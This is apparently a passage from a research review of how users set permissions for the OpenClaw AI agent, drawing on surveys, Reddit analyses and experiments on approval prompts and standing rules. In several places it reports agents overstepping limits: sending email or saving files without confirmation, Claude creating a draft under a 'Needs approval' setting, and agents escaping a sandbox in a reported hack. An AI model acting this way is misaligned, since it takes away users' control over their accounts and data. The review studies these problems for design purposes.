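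The detection method mostly matched words and patterns, including ordinary web addresses, so the 85% doesn't measure danger. People may also have read a skill carefully without commenting on it. But without feedback, a newcomer has little except the number of downloads to judge a skill by, and the most popular tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads.

Download numbers can be faked. In early 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a harmless test skill called "What Would Elon Do" and used a script to add 4,000 downloads, as 404 Media reported. The Stack reported that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment. The inflated count evidently attracted people with technical skills too, though some may have read the skill first or just been curious.

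Popularity may still be somewhat useful as a guide. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found almost no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on another directory, skills.sh, whereas up to 10.9% of all skills on ClawHub had them. The comparison is uneven because it sets the most popular skills in one directory against all the skills in another.

The absence of a warning from an automated scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 38% of the skills that all three had checked. Two people also judged a sample of 180 skills by hand for the study. The scanners caught an estimated 22% to 61% of the skills that these reviewers thought needed a closer look, depending on the scanner.

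About 12% of the Reddit suggestions that Akhond and colleagues collected were about whether to trust skills, and one person advised others to write their own. Many users seem to want less work than that. According to *VeriGrey* (2026), the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub was "Find Skills", which lets the agent find and add new skills by itself. Once a user installs it, the agent may start using skills the user has never seen.

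## How users judge the risk and why they grant access

Configuration files show that few OpenClaw users restricted their agents, but not why. Two studies from 2026 offer some evidence about the reasons. One analysed what users wrote on Reddit, and the other had students use OpenClaw and rate it after each task. Both suggest that people notice the risk of giving an agent access, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Neither study recorded the settings that people chose for themselves.

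### What users wrote on Reddit

For *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, published in September 2026, Ma, Yang and colleagues collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names between 31 January and 26 April. An automated screen removed those that weren't about the writer's own experience. OpenAI's model GPT-5 mini then labelled each remaining post with what the writer cared about (such as privacy, cost or reliability), whether they got it, the part of the agent involved, and any consequence the post reported. For example, "I am an absolute beginner and do not know where to start" counts as an unmet wish for ease of use, concerning installation, with no consequence. The final sample had 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 reported a consequence.

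Six people checked the model's labels on 400 posts and agreed about 94% of the time on what the writer cared about and 96% on the consequence. But they could see the model's answer before giving their own, and the team had used the same 400 posts to refine its instructions. Agreement was much lower on some of the rarer labels, and risk is among the rarest consequences.

The study counts posts rather than people, so one enthusiast who writes fifty posts counts as much as fifty users who write one each. Some of the writers may not be ordinary users. Two of the paper's illustrative excerpts praise the same hosted service under the same odd name, "Run Lobster (OpenClaw)", which looks like advertising.

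Only 8.2% of posts were mainly about what the agent could access, compared with 13.0% about its token use and cost. The table shows how often writers got what they cared about, grouped by the consequence they reported.

| Consequence | Posts | Writer got what they cared about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Task results | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Cost | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of supervising | 1,914 | 29.4% |
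| Risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

A post counted under risk only if it reported or clearly anticipated some harm, such as lost data or a leak. This definition partly explains why the figure is as low as 10.7%, and the figure is not a failure rate. People whose agents never leaked anything also seldom post about it. The supervision figure has a milder version of the same problem, because the instructions defined that category by burdens such as checking and "babysitting".

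One researcher then read 240 of the posts closely, and the findings about access come from this reading. In posts about pursuing their own goals, users kept giving the agent more access. Someone with no coding knowledge wanted to know how to get it "actually doing work autonomously". Another user was arranging for the agent to have "a phone number, and access to a debit card". Only 40 of the 240 excerpts came from this group of posts, whose writers were mostly pleased with the agent. The paper gives no count of how many users widened access and how many narrowed it.

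People who posted about security and privacy mostly described the access they had granted and rarely described any damage. One was afraid to connect the agent to company data. Another had found that anyone else with an account on the same computer could read OpenClaw's configuration file, including its access tokens. According to Ma and colleagues, users treated this exposure as something they had fixed at installation.

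This seems to conflict with the finding that users kept widening access. The paper's explanation is that people change the limits between jobs but not during them. The two findings also come from different posts, quite possibly by different people, though a single user could do both, as Summer Yue did when she moved on from her test inbox.

Users who worry about access can also be wrong about where the risk is. In one post quoted by Ma and colleagues, a user says that OpenClaw's default lets anyone who finds the machine's address take control. Ma and colleagues repeat this as fact, but it was roughly right only for container images, not for an ordinary installation. The same user also listed the sandbox and limits on tools among the things to add, and those were missing by default.

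### Gates, records and requests

Ma and colleagues argue that "human oversight" lumps together three mechanisms that users experience very differently:

- A gate is a limit that the user sets once and that then holds without anyone watching.
- A record, such as a log of the agent's actions, lets the user check the work afterwards.
- A request needs an answer while the agent is still working, as a permission prompt does.

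Users who described approval steps and records of the agent's actions were mostly content. One approved outgoing messages ("nothing sends without a human") but took no other part in the work. Another switched to an interface that displayed the agent's tool calls and found it "a huge sanity saver".

The complaints were about permission requests. A user with a Mac Mini asked how to stop the agent from requesting permission for things they had just told it to do, and took the prompts as a sign that "I haven't set things up correctly". Another ran the agent on a machine without a screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step. Ma and colleagues conclude that the number of requests matters less than whether they ask about something the user has already decided and whether they reach the user. But they didn't measure how many requests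 anyone received, and the OpenClaw user who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals was surely complaining about the number as well.

A gate also differs less from a request than the definitions suggest, since "Nothing sends without a human" still requires somebody to approve every message. The gate is less of a nuisance because the agent finishes its work before it needs approval, and the message can wait. Ruth's agent can draft six invoice reminders overnight for her to read over breakfast, but if it stopped to ask permission halfway through the first, she would have only one unfinished reminder in the morning.

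The study has some evidence against a general dislike of approvals. Writers got what they cared about in 67.7% of posts about approval and other forms of human oversight, the same share as for task results and well above the 54.6% for all posts. Some of these writers, though, may have been describing a safeguard they had only just set up.

### Twenty students and an email to a professor

In *Assistant or Actor?* (July 2026), Pochampally, An and Chen tested OpenClaw with 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. Each student received $20 for a session of about 45 minutes on the researchers' machine, which held invented documents and a test email account. After each of five tasks, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven questions, including how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

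| Task, in the order given | Stakes, as the researchers set them | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
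| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to approve the agent's actions far more for the email than for any other task, and each of these differences was statistically significant. They wanted this least for the submission check, even though a mistake there could lower their grade. Their trust evidently depended on the task, and high stakes alone weren't enough to make them want to be asked.

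The researchers classed the submission check as irreversible, but it was less dangerous than that label suggests. The agent only named the final version and looked for missing materials, and the student could check its answer before handing anything in. In effect, the comparison is between an agent that gives advice and one that acts.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. The email was both, and no other task involved an action that was only one, so we can't tell from this design which property mattered. A follow-up could add the permanent deletion of a private file, such as Ruth's lease, which is irreversible but which nobody else sees. It could also add a new entry in a shared calendar, which others see but the user can remove. If irreversibility matters most, people should want to approve the deletion and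 care much less about approving the calendar entry.

Two other features of the study may have raised the score for the email. The students' version of OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to them, so they rated how much they wanted to approve the email just after being surprised. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, when the agent was still new to them.

All 20 students said the riskiest part of the email task was that OpenClaw sent the message without asking for confirmation, although most thought the message was adequate or good. One wrote that sending without a check might be risky, but that OpenClaw "did a good job with the information provided". Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job well but regrets that it acted without explicit authorisation.

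Delegation regret differs from overreach because it can arise even when the agent does exactly what the user asked. In the email task, one student admitted telling the agent to send the message but still expected it to pause for review, since the student might have wanted to add or remove something. In the scheduling task, 8 of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, which is closer to overreach.

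The email also received the lowest score for success, so some students may have wanted a preview because they were disappointed with the text and would have improved it. Still, a success score of 3.70 doesn't seem low enough to explain the approval score of 4.65.

After the session, 18 of the 20 said that OpenClaw was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, yet none ruled out using it. Nine would keep it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday ones. Fifteen asked for better previews of what the agent was about to do, but they had seen it send only one email. Someone who has to read twenty previews a day may start to skim them, as the students in the app-store experiment apparently did with permission screens.

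Pochampally and colleagues studied only experts, but they expect less technical people to want approval at least as much. That is plausible, and the browser studies weakly support it, since users who appeared to be skilled clicked through more warnings.

### People who say no

Many people don't want such an agent at all. Android Authority, a technology website, asked readers of its OpenClaw coverage whether they would give a language model full access to their computer. About 2,400 voted, most of them in February 2026. *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line* (Horne, 2026) reports that 43% said no for security reasons and 27% weren't interested. One in four would allow it if it were properly secured, and fewer than 4% had no worries.

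Readers chose whether to vote, so the poll is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Some voters had also just read about the danger, because Android Authority placed the poll in an article about prompt injection. The poll does at least cover the kind of access that OpenClaw has by default.

The market research firm Conjointly also found reluctance in a broader survey of 1,442 Australian adults in October 2026 (Laguilles, 2026, *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*). Of these adults, 26% would consider using a personal AI agent and 51% would not. Half wouldn't let an agent do any of ten common tasks without checking with them first, compared with 40% of the 1,385 Americans who answered the same questions.

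Australians' willingness to let an agent act unsupervised roughly followed the pattern that the student study would suggest. A quarter would let it add to a shopping list and 17% would let it manage a calendar, but only 8% would let it book travel and 7% make a purchase. The odd exception was negotiating a lower bill, which came second at 19% although it involves money and another party. People may be more relaxed about negotiating if they think the worst outcome is getting no discount. If so, the loss they imagine matters at least as much as whether an action is visible or final.

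Laguilles doesn't say how Conjointly chose its respondents or whether it adjusted the results to match the population. The only poll here that represents all American adults is about healthcare. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that people were generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks, as long as humans review what it does.

In other surveys, the share of Americans who say they use AI agents depends heavily on the wording. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults use agentic AI, while *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that 68% use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. The two groups of respondents almost certainly had different things in mind, and many of the 68% may have been thinking of chatbots. Half of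 the respondents in Bacudo's survey were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card even for a purchase they had requested, the same unease that the students felt about the email.

General questions about trust also produce much more favorable answers than questions about a specific action. *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) describes an Accenture survey in which 74% said they trust such an agent more than their best friend, but only about one in ten would trust it to complete a transaction without their approval. *Qualcomm survey unsurprisingly finds people want AI agents on their wearables* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that about 70% of 12,000 owners and buyers of wearable devices wanted an agent to manage their devices and tasks, while nearly 60% wanted to keep their wearable data private or approve any sharing. Qualcomm makes chips for these devices,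 so it has a commercial interest in the first figure being high.

The public can be cautious about AI agents while users choose loose settings, because the people who install agents may be the least worried. If only the carefree 4% of Android Authority's voters installed OpenClaw, every user among them would be carefree, however worried the other readers were. Webster (2026), in *Who Really Wants an AI Personal Assistant?*, reports that experience with AI predicts who is ready to hand over control first, and that people do so "one key at a time". Studying people who decline an agent is therefore a poor way to learn why others install one.

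### Do users not know, or do they accept the risk?

Ignorance is the obvious explanation for loose settings, and it has some support. Zheng and colleagues say that non-technical users often lack the expertise to recognise complex attacks, but they didn't measure this. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) has better evidence. Its participants had never used an agent before and generally didn't know what to expect when they sent it a prompt. Some gave it only the first step of a task, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Participants learned what the agent could do by watching what it did. Someone who learns this way might discover that an agent can delete files only after it has deleted some.

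A user can also misjudge how much an agent can see when it handles a small request. Jin and colleagues give the example of asking OpenClaw to reply to one email. To do this, an agent with broad privileges may be able to see the rest of the mailbox, the contacts, related calendar entries and local files. Over time, the pattern of messages alone could reveal when Ruth is away from home. She could ask the agent for a list of its tools, as a user did in a session that Willison published, but she would learn little from an entry such as "Run a shell command".

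However, many users seem to know that agents are risky in general. Before using OpenClaw, 15 of the 20 students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues listed security and unintended actions among their concerns, and 14 listed the privacy of their files or accounts. As in Wu and Wermke's survey of developers, knowing about the risk may not make people more careful. *Are You Sure?* (2026) found that people could tell which tasks were risky but did not act differently as a result.

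Users most likely know about the risks of agents in general but not about what their own agent can do. Ruth may well have heard that agents can go wrong and still not know that hers runs any command without asking. A sentence about what this agent can do on her laptop might help her, but a stronger warning about AI in general would not.

The rival explanation is that people grant access because the agent is no use without it. A writer for the network company Cisco (2026) installed OpenClaw on a Mac to delegate small jobs by iMessage, such as rebooking a restaurant. The integration required permission to control the Messages app and full disk access for the terminal, the program that runs commands. The writer found that level of privilege significant, but no smaller grant would have provided the feature. Krebs on Security (2026) attributes OpenClaw's large following to how simple it makes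 "vibe coding", in which people build software by describing what they want. Vibe coding also requires an agent that can write files and run programs.

This explanation fits the Reddit users who kept widening access, and it fits the fact that far more posts are about results than about harm. Users benefit every day from access that may never harm them. But usefulness explains some permissions better than others. Ruth's agent needs her mail to chase invoices, but it doesn't need her tax returns for anything she has asked it to do. She may leave them accessible because sorting out which folders it needs takes work, and because she can't predict what she will want from it next month.

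### Set-up, interruptions and isolation

The Reddit posts give a fair amount of support to difficulty of set-up as an explanation. Of the study's six groups of posts, the one about who could use the agent at all had the lowest share of satisfied writers, at 42.8%, and nearly half of its posts concerned installation. One user who had finished called the process "still annoying as hell to setup". Another said they would probably have given up halfway without a guide. After spending an evening getting the agent to answer on Telegram, a user may not want to spend another setting up a sandbox that needs Docker.

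None of the configuration files in the 36 user backups restricted commands, which fits this explanation but fits inertia equally well. A user who keeps a default may have found the alternative too hard or may never have thought about it, and in the second case it's misleading to say that she granted access. If difficulty was the main obstacle, many users should have switched to automatic review since version 2.0 made it a menu choice, but nobody seems to have published how many did.

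Interruption is even more clearly limited as an explanation, because it can't account for the settings of people who never saw a prompt. It can explain why people turn prompts off, as developers told Salerno and colleagues, and as the Mac Mini owner on Reddit was trying to do, but most people who installed OpenClaw after its default changed had no prompts to turn off. Interruption may still discourage them from turning prompts on, but only if they expect the nuisance before they have experienced it.

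Some users grant a lot of access because they have put the agent where it can do little harm. One Reddit user creates a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, for each agent, so letting the agent run any command may be sensible. Students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues tended to agree that they would be comfortable with the agent only in a sandbox or a low-risk setting (4.00 out of 5). Isolation also reassured most developers in the survey by Salerno and colleagues.

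Isolating an agent can protect users less than they think. Horne notes that most of Android Authority's readers voted before the Hugging Face hack, in which AI agents escaped an apparently sandboxed environment, and wonders how sure anyone can be that an agent is contained. For most home users, the larger gap in protection is probably that the agent is signed in to their real accounts, as it was on Yue's Mac Mini.

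### What would tell the explanations apart

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same person. Ruth might accept the defaults in the first week because she doesn't know about them, add her mailbox in the third because giving the agent her calendar went well, and have it ask for approval less often in the sixth because she is teaching. If a survey asked for her main reason, she would give whichever one she remembered. An experiment that changed one factor at a time for randomly chosen users would be more informative.

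| Explanation | Change to test | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Show users at set-up what the agent can read and do on their own computer | More of them choose narrower access |
| Usefulness | Offer narrower access, which for half the users still covers every task they want | Users accept it when it covers their tasks and refuse it when it doesn't |
| Difficulty | Replace a manual safety setting with a single button | More users turn it on |
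| Interruption | Collect approvals at the end of a job for half of those who have them on | Fewer in that half turn approvals off |
| Isolation | Give half the users a separate machine for the agent | They allow more on it than the others do on their everyday computers |

Inertia needs a separate test because it could hide any of the other explanations. Half of new users could see a set-up screen with no option preselected and have to choose full access, automatic review or prompts before continuing. If most of them choose something other than full access, while most users with today's set-up keep it, the default explains much of the pattern in the configuration files.

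The test of whether ignorance explains users' choices also needs to check what people learned. Like Chrome's redesigned warning, a new screen might change those choices through its layout alone. A short quiz a week later on what the agent can reach would show whether knowledge played a part. Researchers would need volunteers willing to share their settings for several weeks. They would also need people who don't read Reddit threads about OpenClaw or study computer science, to reach beyond the groups studied so far.

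## Rules set in advance and rules learned from past choices

Someone like Ruth, the piano teacher, may want something between approving every action and letting an agent make decisions out of her sight. In mid-2026, few products offered this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June and reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions. The commercial agents mostly either asked for approval repeatedly or let a model make decisions that the user could barely see or control.

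ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but Claude once created an email draft under it without asking, and explained afterwards that it had inferred permission from the request. Codex let users switch automatic review on or off, but only for all tools at once.

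The proposals, most of them academic, were more varied. Twelve of the 21 were designed to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by accepting rules in plain language or by predicting them. In *AC4A* (2026), a user can say in plain language that the agent may see her July appointments, and the software drafts a formal permission for her to check. But only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Users may also wrongly believe that withdrawing a permission has ended the agent's access. In *AC4A*, two permissions can cover the same calendar entries, so the agent can still see them after one is removed.

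### An experiment with standing rules

The obvious remedy is to let users set permissions once, by category, before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 American adults, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each received $10 for a session of about 11 minutes.

Participants supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven belonged to the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: nobody had asked the assistant to buy a lounge pass or read private messages, for example. Everyone saw the same plain-language description of each action, but they had different ways of controlling it:

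- With per-action approval, 34 people allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- With automatic review, 44 people decided only what a model passed on to them. The model had judged each action before the study. It allowed eight and passed on ten, including all seven cases of overreach, but blocked nothing by itself.
- With standing rules, 35 people set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The options were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never", with none preselected.

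By Yan's counts, the 34 people with per-action approval each faced seven overreach actions, 238 in all. They approved 96, so they blocked 142.

| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-action approval | 18.0 | 142 of 238 (59.7%) | 142.1 seconds |
| Automatic review | 10.0 | 166 of 308 (53.9%) | 120.0 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 97 of 245 (39.6%) | 128.8 seconds |

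These rates agree with Yan's tables, which give 59.6% and 53.9% for the first two groups and an average of 2.8 blocked actions out of seven for the third. The first two groups' rates are 20.1 and 14.3 percentage points higher than the third's, or 20.1 and 14.5 points after Yan adjusts for the order of the actions and differences between them. The first gap is fairly well supported, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 8.1 to 32.1 points. The second was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

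People in all three groups allowed most of the required actions, so the better-protected groups weren't refusing everything. All three groups felt about equally in control.

The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but didn't reliably save time. People with standing rules spent an average of about 98 seconds answering prompts, which leaves about 31 seconds for setting the rules. Someone who kept the same rules for a month would set them only once, so Yan expects the savings to grow with use.

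### Why the rules gave less protection

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Only 26 rules decided in advance whether an action could run, 16 with "never" and 10 with "allow". Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 prompted participants for a decision. Participants approved 133 of those when prompted, about nine in ten of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

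The rules themselves did slightly more good than harm. If people with standing rules had approved each action they were asked about as often as people with per-action approval did, they would have refused about 118 of the 199 requests. Together with the 31 automatic blocks, those refusals would have stopped 61% of the overreach, slightly more than per-action approval did. The whole gap therefore came from the prompts, where people with standing rules were more likely to approve each of the seven actions.

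| Overreach action | Approved with per-action approval | Approved with automatic review | Approved with standing rules, when asked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
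| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Some of this difference arises because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, so those who did see one were probably more permissive than average. But this can't explain much of it, because if everyone with a "never" rule would have refused and everyone with an "allow" rule would have approved, the group's overall approval rate would have been 60%, still 20 points above the rate with per-action approval. Nearly everyone approved the airport call, so many participants may not have considered it overreach, but leaving it out widens the gap to about 22 points.

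Haste is also a poor explanation for why people with standing rules approved so much. They spent about nine seconds on each prompt, compared with about eight for people who were asked to approve every action, though the second group's prompts included simple lookups. They didn't face an unusual number of prompts either, since the automatic-review group saw about as many and blocked more. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the dangerous part, but Yan's data can't show the reason.

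The reasons for choosing "ask" are a little clearer. Before the task, Yan asked everyone about two examples in each category, such as deleting an obvious duplicate and permanently deleting an old record. Of the 114 "ask" rules, 53 came from people who had given different answers to the two examples. They had no single rule for the category, and "ask" was the only option that allowed for both answers. Another 51 came from people who had wanted to be asked in both cases. Narrower categories might help the first group but would do little for the second.

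Broad "never" rules could also block necessary actions. Participants set only six "never" rules outside the category of private information, but these blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required. For instance, anyone who banned all spending lost the ride to the airport along with the lounge pass.

Private information was different because both actions in that category were overreach. Choosing "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything useful, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 requests. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since they couldn't have known beforehand that nothing useful would come up, but their approvals were less cautious than the preferences they had stated. Across all categories, participants saw 56 prompts for overreach after answering "never" to a matching example, and they approved 24 of them.

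### What one simulated day leaves out

Participants in the experiment could not lose money or a real document, so they may have been more relaxed about the lounge pass than they would be at home. But Yan had also told them to supervise the assistant like a new employee, described each action clearly and asked for at most 18 decisions, which are close to ideal conditions for per-action approval. Few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a planted dangerous request, and students in the app-store experiment refused fewer forbidden apps as the weeks passed. A "never" rule doesn't become less strict over time, so a longer study might narrow the gap or even reverse it.

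Five of the 18 actions fit none of the four categories, so they ran automatically for people with standing rules. This was harmless in the study because all five were required tasks, such as adding the trip to the calendar. A real agent will eventually take a risky action that fits no category. Yan also built a working prototype that asks the user in such cases, which is safer but brings back some of the prompts.

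A real system must also recognise which category an action belongs to. In the experiment, Yan assigned the categories by hand. In a separate test, a language model sorted 120 tools from their descriptions, many chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. A simulated "never" rule then failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. The automatic-review group in the experiment had a similar advantage over real users, because their reviewer flagged every overreach action.

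The standing-rules group also differed from the others in when they decided, how broad their decisions were and which prompts they saw, so the result doesn't show that writing one's own rules makes people careless. Recruitment is a smaller concern, because Yan assigned the first participants at random but later added more to the standing-rules group alone. Among those recruited before that, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

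### Making a narrow rule from one approval

Users could also set rules while the agent works, when they have a concrete case in front of them. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a system for this called ConLeash. It describes each action by what the agent reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the action changes. When the agent tries to search a file, a prompt lets the user allow searches of that file, its folder or the folder above. Later searches inside the chosen boundary run without a prompt, but a search of the user's whole home folder triggers a new one.

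Sixteen people tried ConLeash alongside ordinary prompts offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They gave a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. Earlier permissions then covered 41.9% of the agent's actions. People thus seem willing to grant lasting permissions when those permissions are narrow, which fits Yan's finding that many "ask" rules came from mixed feelings about a broad category.

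Li and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, and nine of the 16 participants used AI agents daily, so they weren't much like Ruth. The study doesn't show that ConLeash users ended up safer. A new prompt at the boundary gives them a chance to refuse, but in Yan's experiment the people with standing rules approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

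Participants also wrote 48 bans in their own words, such as one on sending a tax form to anyone, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of them. The other three failed because their wording was too vague to turn into a rule. For example, "don't touch my photos" could mean that the agent must not look at the photos, or only that it must not delete them.

### Predicting the user's answer

Software could learn rules from a user's earlier answers, so the user wouldn't have to write them. Wu and colleagues, who proposed this as an alternative to phone-style permissions, first studied how people decide. In an online study published in November 2025, 203 American adults imagined that they were training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about sharing data with its tools. For each piece of data, they could always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. Five of the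 questions also included requests for data the assistant didn't need.

Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but only 22.2% of those about finance. Their answers also varied within a subject. For travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving the calendar, compared with 17.8% of those involving online file storage, which held things like passport scans. Older people gave fewer lasting permissions, and people more familiar with AI were more willing to share.

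Participants also shared data more often when they thought the tool needed it. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. Every question carried a warning that the assistant might ask for too much, yet 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once.

Wu and colleagues then gave a language model each person's background, past answers and some predictions based on people with similar answers. The model predicted new answers correctly 85.1% of the time. Participants had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so a model that predicted they would allow every request would have matched that percentage. Without past answers, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly below that baseline. With one to four past answers, it rose to 77.7%.

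The predictor was 85.1% accurate, but it granted 15.2% of the requests that people wanted to refuse. Limiting it to confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but it then covered only 26% of requests and left the rest to the user. Accuracy was lowest for payment details, at 59.1%, where a mistake would matter most. Most of those errors were refusals to share details that people were willing to share, so an agent that relied on the predictor would block most good purchases along with many bad ones.

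The team tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of participants' choices. The rest were answers for one occasion, from people who wanted to be asked again. Prediction thus worked fairly well for people who had already made up their minds, but the test gives little evidence of how well it would work in the cases that Yan's participants set to "ask".

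### Telling the software what you want

Perhaps users could just describe their preferences. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 people in Britain and the United States to write a short statement about privacy and then decide on phone permissions, such as whether a given app could use the camera. The study collected 14,682 decisions. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched people's individual choices 66.5% of the time without the statements and 70.4% with them.

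The average gain was small, but agreement rose by 55 points for one person and fell by 33 for another. The statements helped people with firm, consistent views, including one who wanted to grant every permission. They could lower agreement when someone's choices contradicted what they had written. Adding eight of a person's actual decisions made the model stricter but didn't raise agreement. This is less encouraging than Wu's result, perhaps because Wu's participants answered many similar questions.

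A model's agreement with the user isn't always desirable. In six scenarios where the app had no good reason for access, participants refused only 55% of the time. After reading the model's explanation, about 60% sided with the model when they had allowed something it would deny, but only 27% did when they had refused something it would allow. The explanations may have pointed out risks people had missed, or they may just have been persuasive. Groschupp and colleagues say they can't tell which.

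The model could also pass uncertain cases to the user. With a very strict threshold for granting access, it decided 64% of cases itself and never allowed anything the person had refused, but in 30% of the cases it decided, it refused something the person had allowed. A phone app usually still works without one permission, but an agent might stop halfway through a booking, and Ruth would have to find out why.

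The models in these studies are now old, but newer ones don't seem to predict people's choices much better from a profile. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine models information about 1,000 participants in five earlier studies, including Wu's, and had them predict each participant's answers to questions about sharing data. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. Including a person's attitudes and experience with AI raised accuracy by only about three points on average, and larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference. The 40.4% isn't comparable with Wu's 85.1%, because most of the questions had four or five possible answers and the models saw none of the person's earlier choices. Stated attitudes often predicted answers less well than experience with AI did, because people who say they worry about privacy may share their data anyway.

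### When a tired approval becomes a rule

Learning from actual choices avoids the gap between what people say and what they do, but it treats every choice as a real preference. In the study by Li and colleagues, 13 of the 16 people said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Software that learned from their choices would treat those clicks as evidence that they trusted the tools.

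Suppose Ruth's agent asks her to approve twelve messages to parents at the end of a long teaching day, and she approves them all after reading the first three. The ninth mentions another family's unpaid fees. If the agent learns from her answers, it now has twelve examples of her allowing messages to parents, so it stops asking. A mistake she made once while tired has become a rule, and she has fewer chances to notice and correct it because the agent no longer asks her.

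Researchers usually test such a system by comparing its decisions with what the user clicked, so software that copied all of Ruth's tired approvals would score 100%. On 24 occasions, Yan's participants approved an action after saying "never" to a similar example. They may have reconsidered after seeing the details, or given in. A system that learned from their first answer would block the action, while one that learned from the second would allow it next time without asking.

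Michael and Roesner found two proposals that update a user's permissions from her choices without letting her prevent or undo the update. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) proposes a more careful system that shows its reasoning, reuses the user's earlier decisions only when they clearly settle the new case, and otherwise asks her. This reduces guessing, but it doesn't help if she made the earlier decisions without reading the prompts.

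*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six permission designs using simulated users and found that user input could considerably improve privacy and security, that designers must account for permission fatigue, and that no design was best in every situation. Simulations are an inexpensive way to find bad designs early. But models imitated individuals poorly in *PrivacySim*, so we can't use simulations to predict how quickly a real person would start approving everything.

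### Categories, wording and the "ask" option

Categories should probably be narrower than "send or publish information". Ruth could let the agent send lesson reminders to parents on her list, have it ask before writing to anyone new, and forbid it to mention fees to anyone except the family concerned. She is unlikely to think of all this at set-up, and a long form would put her off. It seems better to start with a few broad rules and offer narrower ones when a real case comes up, as ConLeash does. Yan similarly suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could propose a rule for that recipient and let the user confirm it. The system should make that offer at a quiet moment, not during a run of prompts, so that the user doesn't approve it out of fatigue.

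The wording should make clear what a rule will do. "Access private information" covers both the email Ruth asked the agent to answer and the bank account it looked at on its own. A rule about reading things she didn't ask it to open would be closer to what most people seem to care about, but harder for software to enforce. Showing users two or three examples of what the rule would allow and block could expose vague wording before the rule takes effect.

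"Ask" needs the most explanation because it looks like a cautious middle option but leaves every decision for later. Yan suggests showing users which actions would trigger prompts and roughly how often. For actions the agent can reverse, a short countdown with a cancel button could replace the prompt. "Ask" still makes sense when the details matter and the action is final. For example, students wanted to see an email to a professor before it was sent, even when they thought the agent had written it well (delegation regret). But if Ruth knows she never wants the agent in her bank account, she should choose "never" in advance, while she is calm, because a later prompt will probably come with a plausible reason to say yes.

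## Automatic review and sandboxes in place of the user's approval

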